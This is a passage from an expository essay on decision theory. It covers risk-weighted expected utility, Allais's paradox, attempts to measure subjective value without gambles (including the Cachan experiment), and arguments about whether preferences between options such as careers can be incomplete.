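This theory also shows that an agent can prefer a long series of gambles to the sure option without being committed to accepting a single one. Suppose Anna has r(q) = q² and can commit herself in advance to tossing the coin ten times. If she treats the series as one gamble, its risk-weighted value is about 12.4, compared with 10 for the sure option. For a hundred tosses it is about 142, compared with 100. She agrees with Feller and the other defenders of the long-run argument that the long series is better, but she still refuses a single toss.

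### Allais's case

Buchak's theory permits a pair of choices that Allais described in 1953 and that many people find reasonable. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
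| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because it would be terrible to end up with nothing when they could have had a million for certain. They also choose D over C, because a 10 per cent chance of five million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of one million.

No values for the three prizes fit both choices under the expected-value rule. Let the values of nothing, one million and five million be z, y and x. Then A beats B when

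y > 0.10x + 0.89y + 0.01z, that is, when 0.11y > 0.10x + 0.01z

and C beats D when

0.11y + 0.89z > 0.10x + 0.90z, that is, when 0.11y > 0.10x + 0.01z

These are the same condition, so anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D, however much or little she values five million. A steeper or flatter curve for money, of the sort Bernoulli used to explain caution, makes no difference.

If nothing, one million and five million have the values 0, 1 and 2, and r(q) = q², then A is worth 1. B offers a 99 per cent chance of at least one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, slightly less than A. C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The agent therefore chooses A over B and D over C. An extra 1 per cent chance of a million matters more to her when it makes the million certain than when it raises her chance from 10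 to 11 per cent.

Savage thought these preferences were irrational. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever option a person takes, so by the independence condition they should not affect her choice. If we cover up that column, A looks the same as C, and B looks the same as D.

A case about free information makes Savage's position more persuasive. Before Anna chooses between A and B, a friend offers to tell her whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets a million whichever she chooses. If it is, she faces a choice between a sure million, worth 1, and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million, worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65. She would take the gamble, so accepting the offer amounts to choosing B, which she ranks below A. If she foresees this, she should decline the offer. Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that anyone who violates independence will avoid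 free information in some cases.

Anna can reply that she fears only what she would do with the knowledge, like someone who leaves her credit card at home. That makes her behaviour understandable, but it still counts against the theory, because she has to protect her present plan from a later self who has the same values and risk function and knows more.

Tarsney offers a different reason to limit caution. One option "stochastically dominates" another if, for every level of value, its chance of reaching at least that level is as high or higher, and for some level it is higher. Nearly everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational, and it is also irrational on Buchak's theory. Taken alone, Anna's coin toss doesn't dominate the sure 1, because it has a lower chance of yielding at least 1. But suppose she cares about her total, which also includes an amount she can't affect and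 knows little about. Say this amount is as likely to be positive as negative, and lies more than s units from zero with probability e^(−s/10), so it has about a 50% chance of being within seven units of zero.

| Chance of a total of at least | With the sure 1 | With the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 20.3% | 21.6% |

The coin toss now gives a better chance of reaching any given level, including those not in the table. Tarsney proves that, if the background uncertainty is large enough and extreme totals aren't too improbable, the option with the higher expected value dominates. Dominance requires much more uncertainty when that higher value depends on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, so under his theory people may refuse such long shots.

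Tarsney's argument for averaging is better than the long-run one, because it applies to a single choice and relies on a principle that cautious people accept. It is strongest for someone who wants as much good in the world as possible, since her choice affects only a small part of the total. It is weaker for someone who judges each choice by what it brings her, and Tarsney would need a further argument that she is wrong to do so.

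### Describing the outcomes more finely

Others accept Allais's choices and keep the expected-value rule by arguing that outcomes include more than the prizes. Broome gives a simpler example. A man prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, which bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to be a coward. His preferences seem circular. The circle disappears if we count staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering as a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome.

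In Allais's case, someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing B gets nothing and knows that she gave up a certain million. Suppose the values of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 1.2, and this regret lowers the value of getting nothing by 2. The expected value of B is then 0.99, so A is better. After choosing D she has less reason for regret, since she would probably have got nothing anyway. D is worth 0.12 and C is worth 0.11. Once regret is counted, she therefore maximises expected value by choosing A and D.

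Regret can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anna may not switch to B even when someone offers her a pill that would prevent her from feeling regret. Paul Weirich therefore suggested in 1986 that the value of a sum depends partly on the risks a person ran to get it, whatever she feels. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley argued in 2015 that people can value chances themselves, so a half chance of a prize need not be worth half as much as the prize. That year Richard Pettigrew also reformulated Buchak's theory so that attitudes to risk are part of what an agent desires. The blog post *Localism in decision theory* commends his version for treating a desire for risk as a desire, instead of adding a third attitude to belief and desire.

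We can always do this. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the expected value of B is 1.09 and its risk-weighted value is 0.9901. If every prize is worth 0.0999 less when it comes from B, the expected value of B also becomes 0.9901. We can adjust C and D in the same way. But we could also do this for someone who prefers a small chance of a million to a larger one, by making every prize worth less when it comes from the larger chance. Unless such adjustments are limited, no preference would violate the rule.

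Buchak compares three rules for deciding when two outcomes really differ:

- Broome counts them as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- Dreier counts them as different only if the agent does prefer one to the other.
- Philip Pettit counts them as different only if they differ in some property that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

Any of these would stop the rule from becoming empty. Broome's relies on a claim about what it is reasonable to care about, so a follower of Hume can't use it. The other two leave that to the agent, but they require us to know her attitudes, and we can't always learn these from her choices. For example, nobody can choose between staying at home when the alternative is Rome and staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, since a person who stays at home has only one alternative.

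*Localism in decision theory* answers the charge of emptiness by arguing that the rule restricts a person's choices given their desires. It doesn't restrict choices alone, since almost any choice would be right for someone with suitable desires. A poker player who enjoys danger makes no mistake by taking a bad bet for the thrill. But if he wants to earn as much as he can over the years, his taste for danger conflicts with that aim.

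This is a good answer for a realist. If Anna wants nothing but money, and her desire for five million is twice her desire for one million, then she breaks the rule by choosing A. We can't excuse her by inventing a desire for safety. A constructivist who works only from choices can't say this, because he has no independent way to find out whether she wants safety. He has to either limit the outcomes in advance, for example to sums of money, or accept that the rule forbids nothing.

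The realist's answer also leaves room for Buchak's view. A desire for safety should affect how Anna feels about the result. If she cares about chance itself, a million won by taking B is worth less to her than a million from A, even after the money is in the bank. Some people may feel this way. Others would be equally happy with either million and would still choose A, because of how the possible outcomes are spread across the tickets before the draw. For them, as Buchak says, caution seems to be a way of pursuing what they want rather than one of the things they want.

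### A value apart from gambles

Buchak's account of Allais's choices and the regret account both predict that Anna will choose A and D, but they differ on how much she values the prizes. On Buchak's account with r(q) = q², the values of nothing, one million and five million were 0, 1 and 2, so going from one million to five million was as big an improvement as going from nothing to one million. On the regret account, the values were 0, 1 and 1.2, so going from one million to five million was only a fifth as big an improvement as going from nothing to one million.

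More choices would help decide between these particular accounts. Buchak proves that, if an agent's preferences meet her conditions, they fix the risk function and the values, apart from the choice of zero and unit. But this result depends on assuming that the agent combines the two by Buchak's formula, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale depends on assuming that the agent averages. A theorist who uses another formula, or describes the outcomes more finely, can fit the same preferences with different values, as with the traveller's two scales.

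It therefore makes sense to ask whether Anna *must* maximise the expectation of her subjective value only if the outcomes have values for her before we consider any gambles. Easwaran's trade-offs and Tarsney's primitive view both depend on such values, as does the claim that Anna is cautious about value itself and doesn't just find each extra million less valuable than the one before. A constructivist who denies that there are such values can still debate whether it is rational to choose A and D, but only as a question about the independence condition. A realist who wants to say more needs some way to find out, without offering Anna a gamble, whether five million is worth twice as much to her as one million or only a fifth more.

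## Whether subjective value can be measured without gambles

The simplest way to find out is to ask Anna whether going from one million to five million would be as big an improvement as going from nothing to one million. The question involves no chances, so her attitude to risk shouldn't affect her answer.

*Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) reports that most economists regard such answers as meaningless because they come from introspection rather than observed choices. But the mathematics behind the question is sound, and older than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *On the notion of measurable utility* (Caldini, 2020) credits the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch with the earliest set of axioms, in 1926. In 1936, the Austrian mathematician Franz Alt showed how comparisons between steps can yield an interval scale.

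### Building a scale from equal steps

Write a→b for the step from outcome a to outcome b. The agent compares steps by size, and a step to something worse counts as less than no step at all. A standard list of conditions appears in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz and three co-authors. In outline, they are:

- The agent can compare any two steps, and her comparisons are transitive.
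- If a→b is at least as large as c→d, then d→c is at least as large as b→a. Reversing two steps reverses their order.
- If a→b is at least as large as a′→b′, and b→c is at least as large as b′→c′, then a→c is at least as large as a′→c′. Larger steps add up to a larger total.
- If one improvement is smaller than another, some outcome marks off a part of the larger one that exactly equals the smaller, starting from either end.
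- However small a step is, a finite number of steps of that size will cover any larger one.

If her answers meet these conditions, there is a function v such that a→b is at least as large as c→d exactly when

v(b) − v(a) ≥ v(d) − v(c)

and v is unique apart from its zero and unit, so it is an interval scale.

To build one for Anna, we start with the step from nothing to €200,000. We then ask what sum would make the next step worth as much to her, and she says €500,000. We repeat the question from there until we reach €5 million.

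| Sum | 0 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.8 million | 3 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

One million is three steps above nothing, and five million is three steps above one million, so Anna should say that these two improvements are equal if we ask her directly. If she doesn't, no set of numbers fits her answers. If she does, her values for nothing, one million and five million are in the proportions 0, 1 and 2. This suggests that she made Allais's choices out of caution, as in Buchak's theory, and not because she cares little for the extra four million.

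Money suits this method because there is always a sum of the right size. There may be no evening exactly halfway in value between a film and a concert. Caldini proves a version of the theorem for outcomes that aren't sums of money, but he still has to assume that the set of outcomes has no gaps.

### Trading one thing for another

We could avoid introspection by watching what Anna gives up. Suppose she would pay up to €30 to exchange a film for a concert, and up to €20 to exchange an evening at home for the film. The step from the film to the concert then seems larger than the step from the evening at home to the film.

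Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, object that this method brings in money as a second thing she values, and works only if the two are "difference independent", meaning that how much a change in one matters to her doesn't depend on how much she has of the other. If a concert makes Anna want money for drinks afterwards, the euros she would give up for it aren't worth the same to her as the euros she would give up for a film.

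The same assumption is needed when both things are goods. Pareto's shopper ranks baskets by multiplying loaves by pieces of cheese. She is indifferent between one loaf with two pieces of cheese and two loaves with one piece, since both score 2, and between two loaves with two pieces and four loaves with one, since both score 4. So a second piece of cheese makes up for the difference between one loaf and two, and between two loaves and four. If the second piece is worth the same to her however much bread she has, these two steps in bread are equal in value, and the value of bread is logarithmic.

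But her choices don't show that the second piece is always worth the same. If the product measures value, the second piece adds 1 when she has one loaf and 4 when she has four. If the logarithm of the product measures value, the second piece adds the same amount however many loaves she has. Both measures rank all baskets in the same order, so she would buy the same things either way. Trade-offs between sure things therefore give a scale only if we already know something about the sizes of steps in value.

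### Separating value from risk attitude

We can compare a value function v, based on Anna's answers about steps, with a utility function u, based on her choices between gambles. Dyer and Sarin imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. Economists would call her risk-averse, because the gamble offers four oranges on average. But suppose she feels that going from none to three is as big an improvement as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then halfway in value between none and eight, so her indifference is consistent with maximising expected subjective value. Dyer and Sarin call her "relatively risk neutral".

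If two oranges are halfway in value for her and she still treats the gamble as equal to three, she is *fond* of risk relative to her values, although economists would still call her risk-averse.

David Bell and Howard Raiffa made a similar distinction in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988). Their decision maker is indifferent between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $5,000 or nothing, which is worth $2,500 on average. He may settle for $1,000 less because he values the first $2,500 far more than the second, which Bell and Raiffa call "strength of preference", and because the uncertainty makes him nervous, which they call "intrinsic risk aversion". If he says that $2,000 is halfway in value between nothing and $5,000, then $500 of the gap comes from how he values money and the other $500 from nervousness.

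According to Dyer and Sarin, Bell and Raiffa also argued that a rational person's intrinsic risk attitude should be constant. For a cautious person this means that

u(x) = −e^(−k·v(x))

where k is positive and larger for more cautious people. Adding the same amount of value to every outcome then makes no difference to her choices. If she is indifferent between a sure value of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10, she must also be indifferent between a sure 14 and an even chance of 10 or 20. The person who averaged square roots of goodness doesn't meet this standard. She treats an even chance of 0 or 100 as equal to a sure 25, but an even chance of 100 or 200 as equal to about 146, not 125.

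Dyer and Sarin show that the proposal also restricts the shapes of the two curves. Let r be a measure of how sharply utility bends at a given sum of money, m the same measure for value, and v′ the value of a little more money at that point. Then

r − m = k·v′

If money has diminishing value, v′ falls as the sum rises. So if r and m are constant but unequal, k can't be constant. Someone who accepts the proposal therefore can't choose the two curves separately.

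Harsanyi denied that utility and strength of preference should differ. Others, such as Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn, replied that the axioms for comparing steps don't mention risk, so they can't imply anything about gambles. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* identifies an assumption under which the two would coincide. Suppose a coin will decide how Anna spends the evening. The assumption is that the size of an improvement on heads, for example from a film to dinner, doesn't depend on what she would get on tails. A cautious person may well deny this, because if tails already gives her dinner, the improvement makes dinner certain and may therefore matter more to her. The assumption plays much the same role as Easwaran's trade-off principle and will persuade much the same people.

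### The early comparisons

Researchers in the 1980s who measured both utilities based on gambles and values based on judged strength of preference mostly found that the two differed. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* (Barron, von Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1984) reported such differences in data that Fischer had published in 1977 on options with several features. In another experiment, the two functions matched in only three of 29 cases, and only ten showed caution relative to value.

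Smidts (1997), in *The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference*, ran a much larger study, questioning 253 farmers in two consecutive years about the prices they might get for their produce. If utility and value were the same, a graph of one against the other would be a straight line. Smidts rejected the straight line in favour of an exponential curve, the shape that Bell and Raiffa proposed. But most of the farmers were intrinsically risk-seeking. The group didn't change significantly between the two years, but the correlation between individual farmers' scores in the two years was low. This is evidence against intrinsic risk attitude being a stable trait, though noisy measurements could also explain the low correlation.

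To get utilities from gambles, the researchers making these comparisons assumed that people maximise expected utility. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that different ways of using gambles then gave different utilities for the same people, and that these discrepancies were as large as those between gambles and judged steps. So the gap between gambles and judged steps might have come from a mistaken assumption about gambles. Krzysztofowicz worked on the comparison in *Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement* (1983), and in 1989 he and Koch suggested abandoning the assumption.

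### Correcting for how people weight probabilities

The main alternative was prospect theory, which Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1979. For a gamble that gives x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise, it replaces expected utility with

w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y)

where w(p) is the weight a person gives to the probability. For gambles of this kind, w works like Buchak's risk function, but it describes what people do and not what they may rationally do. In earlier experiments, people on average gave a chance of one third about its proper weight, but treated a chance of two thirds as if it were about 0.51.

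This matters for the standard gamble. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sum of money and a two-thirds chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise. If she maximises expected utility, the sum has a utility of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. If she weights the chance at 0.51, the sum's utility is only 0.51. An analyst who ignores the weighting will think her utility for money flattens faster than it does. The same happens in medicine, where *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-Dependent Model for Risky Choices* (1995) attributes inflated utilities for poor health to a general dislike of gambling.

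Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999), in *The Discrepancy between Risky and Riskless Utilities*, tested whether correcting for the weights would remove the difference between utilities measured with gambles and values measured without them. They asked people about different lengths of time with migraine, using both gambles and comparisons of differences. With eight participants, the corrected utilities still differed clearly from the values. They then supposed that one method had led people to think of the outcomes as gains and the other as losses. When they removed this difference between the methods, seven participants gave matching results.

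Abdellaoui and colleagues cite this study as support for their own, but they mention only the correction for weights, which failed when used alone. Seven people are also too few to show that two curves are the same, since only a large difference was likely to show up.

### The Cachan experiment

Abdellaoui and colleagues interviewed 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, near Paris, and dropped three who gave erratic answers. They began with a method from Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, that finds equal steps in utility whatever weights a person gives to probabilities. A student compares two gambles:

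- a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and 2,000 francs otherwise
- a one-third chance of some larger sum t₁, and 1,000 francs otherwise

The experimenters adjust t₁ until the student is indifferent. They then replace the 5,000 francs with t₁, find a new sum t₂ in the same way, and continue up to t₆. If w is the weight of a one-third chance, the first answer implies that

w·(u(t₁) − u(5,000)) = (1 − w)·(u(2,000) − u(1,000))

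The right-hand side is the same in every round, so each round adds the same amount of utility. We don't need to know w, as long as it stays the same.

The experimenters next asked about steps directly, with no gambles. They took each student's own t₁ and asked for a sum s₂ such that the preference for s₂ over t₁ was as strong as the preference for t₁ over 5,000 francs. They continued in the same way up to s₆. These are the average answers in francs:

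| Equal steps above 5,000 | From gambles | From judged steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (the same sum, by design) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences between the columns was statistically significant.

The experimenters also asked 34 of the students what sure sum they considered as good as a gamble between 5,000 francs and t₆. When the chance of t₆ was one third, the resulting utilities agreed with both columns. When it was two thirds, the average sure sum was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility, the sum should be four steps up, at about 18,000 francs, and the difference was highly significant. If the two-thirds chance is given a weight of 0.51 instead, the sum should be just over three steps up, at about 14,500 francs, and the remaining difference was not significant.

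This result counts against Bell and Raiffa's proposal as a description of what people do. If people maximised the expectation of some function of value, however curved, gambles with a one-third or two-thirds chance would reveal the same function. The functions differed until the experimenters corrected for the weights, and then no significant gap remained for an intrinsic risk attitude to explain. Bell and Raiffa could still hold that a *rational* person would have such a function.

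A difference that isn't significant may still be real, and all five sums that students gave for judged steps were higher on average than the matching sums from gambles. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that students gave too much weight to the two sums that anchored the questions. The experiment could detect the large discrepancy in the two-thirds gambles, but might have missed a smaller one. The stakes were imaginary, and the probability weights were averages from other studies, applied equally to every student. The agreement also holds only for group averages, because the data were too noisy to test individual students, and the expected-value rule needs an individual's values.

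### Whether the answers mean anything

Dyer and Sarin accept that nobody can check judgements about steps by observing choices. Anna can't choose between two steps the way she chooses between two evenings, because choosing between going from a film to dinner and going from staying in to a film would require her to start from two places at once. Ramsey solved this by letting a coin decide where she starts. Without a coin, she would need to have both outcomes together, for example on different nights, and we would have to assume that what she does on one night doesn't change the value of what she does on the other. Each method assumes a different kind of independence, and someone who doubts both assumptions can rely only on what Anna reports.

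Her word is still some evidence, because we can test it. If her steps didn't add up, we would know that her answers measured nothing. But passing the test isn't enough, because a student who takes "equally strong" to mean "the same amount of money" will give perfectly consistent answers that contain no information about value.

On the whole, the Cachan students neither added the same sum at each step nor multiplied by the same factor. Starting from the average first step, adding the same sum would have led to about 23,300 francs and multiplying by the same factor to about 87,000, whereas the actual figure was 30,161. But an average can hide a mixture of people following different rules.

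A shared habit is harder to rule out. Abdellaoui and colleagues attribute the match between their columns to the similarity of the two tasks. In each round of gambles, a student weighs a possible gain against the same possible loss of 1,000 francs, so he may look for gains that feel equally large. He would then be answering the question about steps twice. They added the questions about sure sums partly to address this problem, since those questions look quite different. This helps, but the sums came from the student's earlier answers to the gambles, so the measurements weren't fully independent.

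The habit could also lie in how people perceive numbers. Psychologists have found that the smallest change a person notices in a weight or a sound is roughly a fixed proportion of it. *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory* (Sinn, 1985) derives a hypothesis about attitudes to risk from this law. If large sums of money look closer together than they are, this will affect both how people judge the steps between sums and which gambles they choose. The two measures would then agree even if neither measured how much people value what the money buys.

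Different methods also don't generally agree. Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, asked people to evaluate gambles by several methods, including ratings, prices and judgements of strength of preference. People ranked the gambles in different orders depending on the method, which is a more basic disagreement than one about the size of the differences in value between them.

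### What agreement would show

Suppose later experiments found the same match for individuals, year after year, for health and leisure as well as money, and with very different questions. It would then be reasonable to believe that a common quantity lies behind the answers, as we do with temperature. Constructivists could still describe each person's choices without mentioning that quantity, but they could not explain why the numbers derived from those choices also predict what she says about steps when no choice is involved.

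It would also help us choose between the traveller's two scales, because we could ask her about the steps between the cities as well as about gambles.

Even with agreement, we would not know what the quantity is. "How much better is this?" could be about pleasure, strength of desire or goodness, and in most cases a person may not need to decide which. The insurance example shows how to separate them, since the mother could say that going from the forged policy to the real one is a large improvement even though she expects to feel no difference. Experiments with sums of money don't include cases like this.

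It also wouldn't show that people maximise expected value, or that they should. Abdellaoui and colleagues found a single scale only by assuming that students treat a two-thirds chance as little better than an even one. If that scale measures the students' subjective value, they were not maximising its expectation. A defender of maximising expected value can call this a mistake about probability, while Buchak could call it a permissible attitude to risk. More questions about steps won't settle that disagreement, because the answers contain no information about how to weigh chances.

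## Whether everything an agent values fits on one scale

Every method of measuring value described so far, with or without gambles, assumes that Anna can compare whatever we ask her about. She can probably do this for sums of money. Careers are harder, because they differ in pay, interest, security and much else, and she may be unable to rank two of them however long she thinks. Her preferences are then incomplete, so no assignment of one number to each outcome will match them.

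### The small-improvement argument

Suppose Anna can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and after careful thought she prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, raising the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars would make her prefer the clarinet to the law, because she likes the better-paid clarinet career more than the original one. But ten dollars is far too little to settle the question, and she still has no preference, so she was not indifferent.

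The philosopher Ronald de Sousa used an argument of this kind against completeness in 1974. Joseph Raz made it well known in the 1980s as an argument about value, and Ruth Chang later based the case of the lawyer and the clarinettist on his work. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject its conclusion, but they set out its form clearly. It has three premises:

- Neither of the original careers is better than the other.
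- The clarinet career with the raise is better than the one without it.
- The clarinet career with the raise is not better than the law career.

If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one of them would be better than the other, and the last premise would be false. So neither career is better than the other, and they aren't equally good. The argument also works for preference if we assume that preference and indifference are transitive.

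Anna has no preference because each career is better in some respects and she has no fixed rate for trading one respect against another. The same difficulty may arise even for a single kind of value. Derek Parfit, whom Dorr and colleagues quote, denied that there are precise truths about which of two pains is worse when they differ greatly in both length and intensity. If he was right, comparing such pains by Edgeworth's area under the curve gives a precise answer where there is no precise truth.

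### What the missing preference could be

Philosophers have explained Anna's hesitation in several ways.

| Explanation | How the careers compare for Anna | What a small raise does |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | She values them equally | Gives her a preference |
| Ignorance | She values one more, or both equally, but can't tell which | May leave her in doubt |
| Vagueness | No ranking of them is definitely correct | May leave the ranking vague |
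| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal | May leave them on a par |
| Incomparability | No comparison between them holds | May leave them incomparable |

Anna has never practised law, so ignorance could explain some of her hesitation, but it poorly explains why the raise makes no difference. Suppose she deals with her doubts by estimating the expected value of each career. If the estimates are equal, a ten-dollar raise should give her a preference, and if they aren't, she should already have had one. Ignorance explains the case only if she also can't say how likely the various possibilities are.

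Broome's "Is incommensurability vagueness?" proposed that Anna's preference may be vague. She may neither clearly prefer the law nor clearly not prefer it, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Broome also argued that incomparability can't exist alongside vagueness. If we keep raising the clarinettist's salary until Anna clearly prefers that career, there is surely no exact dollar at which her preference begins, so at some salaries it must be unclear whether the clarinet career is better. A believer in incomparability will say that the law career is definitely not better at these salaries. But Broome held that if one thing isn't better than another, and it isn't false that the other is better, then the other *is* better. The clarinet career would therefore be better at salaries where this was supposed to be unclear. The problem doesn't arise if the whole range is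 vague, because it is then also unclear whether the law career is better.

Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome's conclusion but give a counterexample to his principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown to a statue, and at some moment it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue's original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier than its original bronze. By Broome's principle the statue must then be heavier, so at least some of the crown must already be part of it, even though the example assumes that this is unclear.

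Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argued that valuable things are always comparable, but in more ways than people suppose. She calls the additional relation parity. In a 2002 article, she defended it by imagining small changes. Applied to Anna, the argument starts with a law career so bad that the clarinet career is clearly better, then improves the law career in small steps until it is the one Anna was offered. Chang thinks that such a small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So the final pair must be comparable, even though neither career is better and they aren't equal. A critic will object that similar reasoning would show that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes a man bald.

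Chang replies to those who prefer vagueness that when a man is a borderline case of baldness, we can settle the matter by deciding how to use the word. Anna can't settle which career is better that way, because a real question remains after she has listed all the considerations. Dorr and colleagues answer with a line of careers that alternates between the clarinet and the law. Each career is better than the previous one of the same kind, but Chang would say of any two neighbours that neither is better than the other. It seems wrong to say of any two neighbours that one is a good career and the other isn't, yet the first career in the line is bad and the last is good. "Good career" is therefore vague, and choosing where good careers begin seems neither more nor less arbitrary than choosing between Anna's two.

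### The argument from language

Dorr and colleagues also give positive arguments that all such things are comparable. They claim that comparability is part of the logic of words like "better", "healthier" and "more".

If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. We make the same inference with other comparatives, such as "as healthy as" or "admires as much as". If two papers could be incomparable, the inference would be a mistake, since neither would be as good as the other and neither would be better. We don't reason this way about every relation; if a carburettor isn't part of a computer, we don't conclude that the computer is part of the carburettor.

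It isn't odd to say "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's" without first checking that the two papers can be ranked. It would be odd if people who say "as good as" took it for granted that the papers can be ranked, as a defender of incomparability could claim.

Another argument starts from the principle that any good career is better than any career that isn't good, just as anyone who is healthy is healthier than anyone who isn't. In a series of clarinet careers that differ only in salary, each paying ten dollars more than the one before, the worst-paid aren't good and the best-paid are. So somewhere in the series, a career that isn't good comes just before one that is. If the small-improvement argument is sound, some law career should be incomparable with both. But if that law career is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't good, and if it isn't good, the good clarinet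 career is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with at least one of them.

One could reply that incomparable careers exist everywhere except at this boundary. But the same argument applies to the boundaries of "very good" and "extremely good", so there would have to be many exceptions. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to these arguments and defend the possibility of incomparability. Because of this conflict, Johan Gustafsson had earlier rejected the principle that a good thing is always better than one that isn't good.

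Dorr and colleagues think that the small-improvement argument rests on confusing "not definitely better" with "not better". They also think it proves too much, because it would count against ordinary claims that two things are equally good. For example, the chair of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be pedantic to object that teaching one more class would then have put either candidate ahead.

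In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl apply comparability to preference and conclude that everyone's preferences are complete. This gives the expected-value rule only limited help. They accept that theorists can define technical terms that don't obey comparability, and a decision theorist could define "preference" that way. And even if Anna must either want one career more or want both equally, it may be vague which is true. She would then have a complete ranking in principle, but no definite numbers to put in the formula.

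### A set of utility functions

We can still represent Anna's preferences numerically if we use several utility functions at once. Suppose that only money and meaning matter to her. The law scores 3 for money and 1 for meaning, and the clarinet scores 1 and 3. If money has weight w, the utility of a career is

u = w·money + (1 − w)·meaning

Anna can't settle on one weight, but she rejects any below 0.3 or above 0.7. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher utility for every remaining weight. A bonus then adds 0.2 to the law career's score for money.

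| Weight on money | Law (3, 1) | Law with bonus (3.2, 1) | Clarinet (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.40 | 2.54 | 1.60 |

At every weight, the law career has higher utility with the bonus than without it. But the clarinet career has higher utility than both versions at low weights and lower utility than both at high weights, so she can't rank it against either. The bonus would have to exceed about 2.67 for the law career to have higher utility than the clarinet career at every weight. If she were indifferent between two careers, they would have equal utility at every weight, and any bonus would make her prefer the career that came with it.

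In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that someone with such preferences, who meets roughly the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apart from completeness, still has a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whichever of two options she prefers. But one option can have a higher expected utility than another on this function without her preferring it. For example, the function with a weight of 0.5 puts the law with the bonus above the clarinet, although Anna has no preference between them.

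In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent both an agent's preferences and the gaps in them. If the preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of functions such that the agent likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

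More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. Anna's preferences would be the same if we kept only the weights 0.3 and 0.7, because whenever both favour an option, every weight between them does too. So we can't tell from her preferences whether she takes a weight of 0.5 seriously. Nor can we tell why her preferences have gaps. Someone who believes in vagueness can treat each function as one way of making her desires precise, while someone who believes in parity or incomparability can use the same set without thinking that any one function could be right.

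According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people think that rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually makes, so it doesn't require completeness. But most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, suggest that she should be able to complete her preferences without breaking the other conditions. Anna could do this by adopting any single weight from her range.

### Choosing without a ranking

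Anna has to do something, even if she can't rank the careers. Her choice would be enough to make her preferences complete if a preference were nothing more than a choice, but Broome points out that a choice doesn't always reveal a preference. In a story attributed to the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey halfway between two equally delicious bales of hay starves because it can't decide between them. A person would take one while remaining indifferent. Anna can likewise pick a career without preferring it.

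If she does this repeatedly, she may lose by it. Suppose she has the law career with the bonus, and someone offers her the clarinet career in exchange. She has no preference, so she accepts. She then accepts an offer to swap the clarinet career for the law career without the bonus, which she likes less than the career she started with. She would also give up as much as 0.2 of her score for money to get the bonus back, and then the exchanges could begin again.

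This resembles the case of Mr S., who kept paying to change jobs, but he preferred each new job to the one before, whereas Anna could have refused either exchange. She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than what she has already given up. Under this rule, she would refuse the law career without the bonus after taking the clarinet career.

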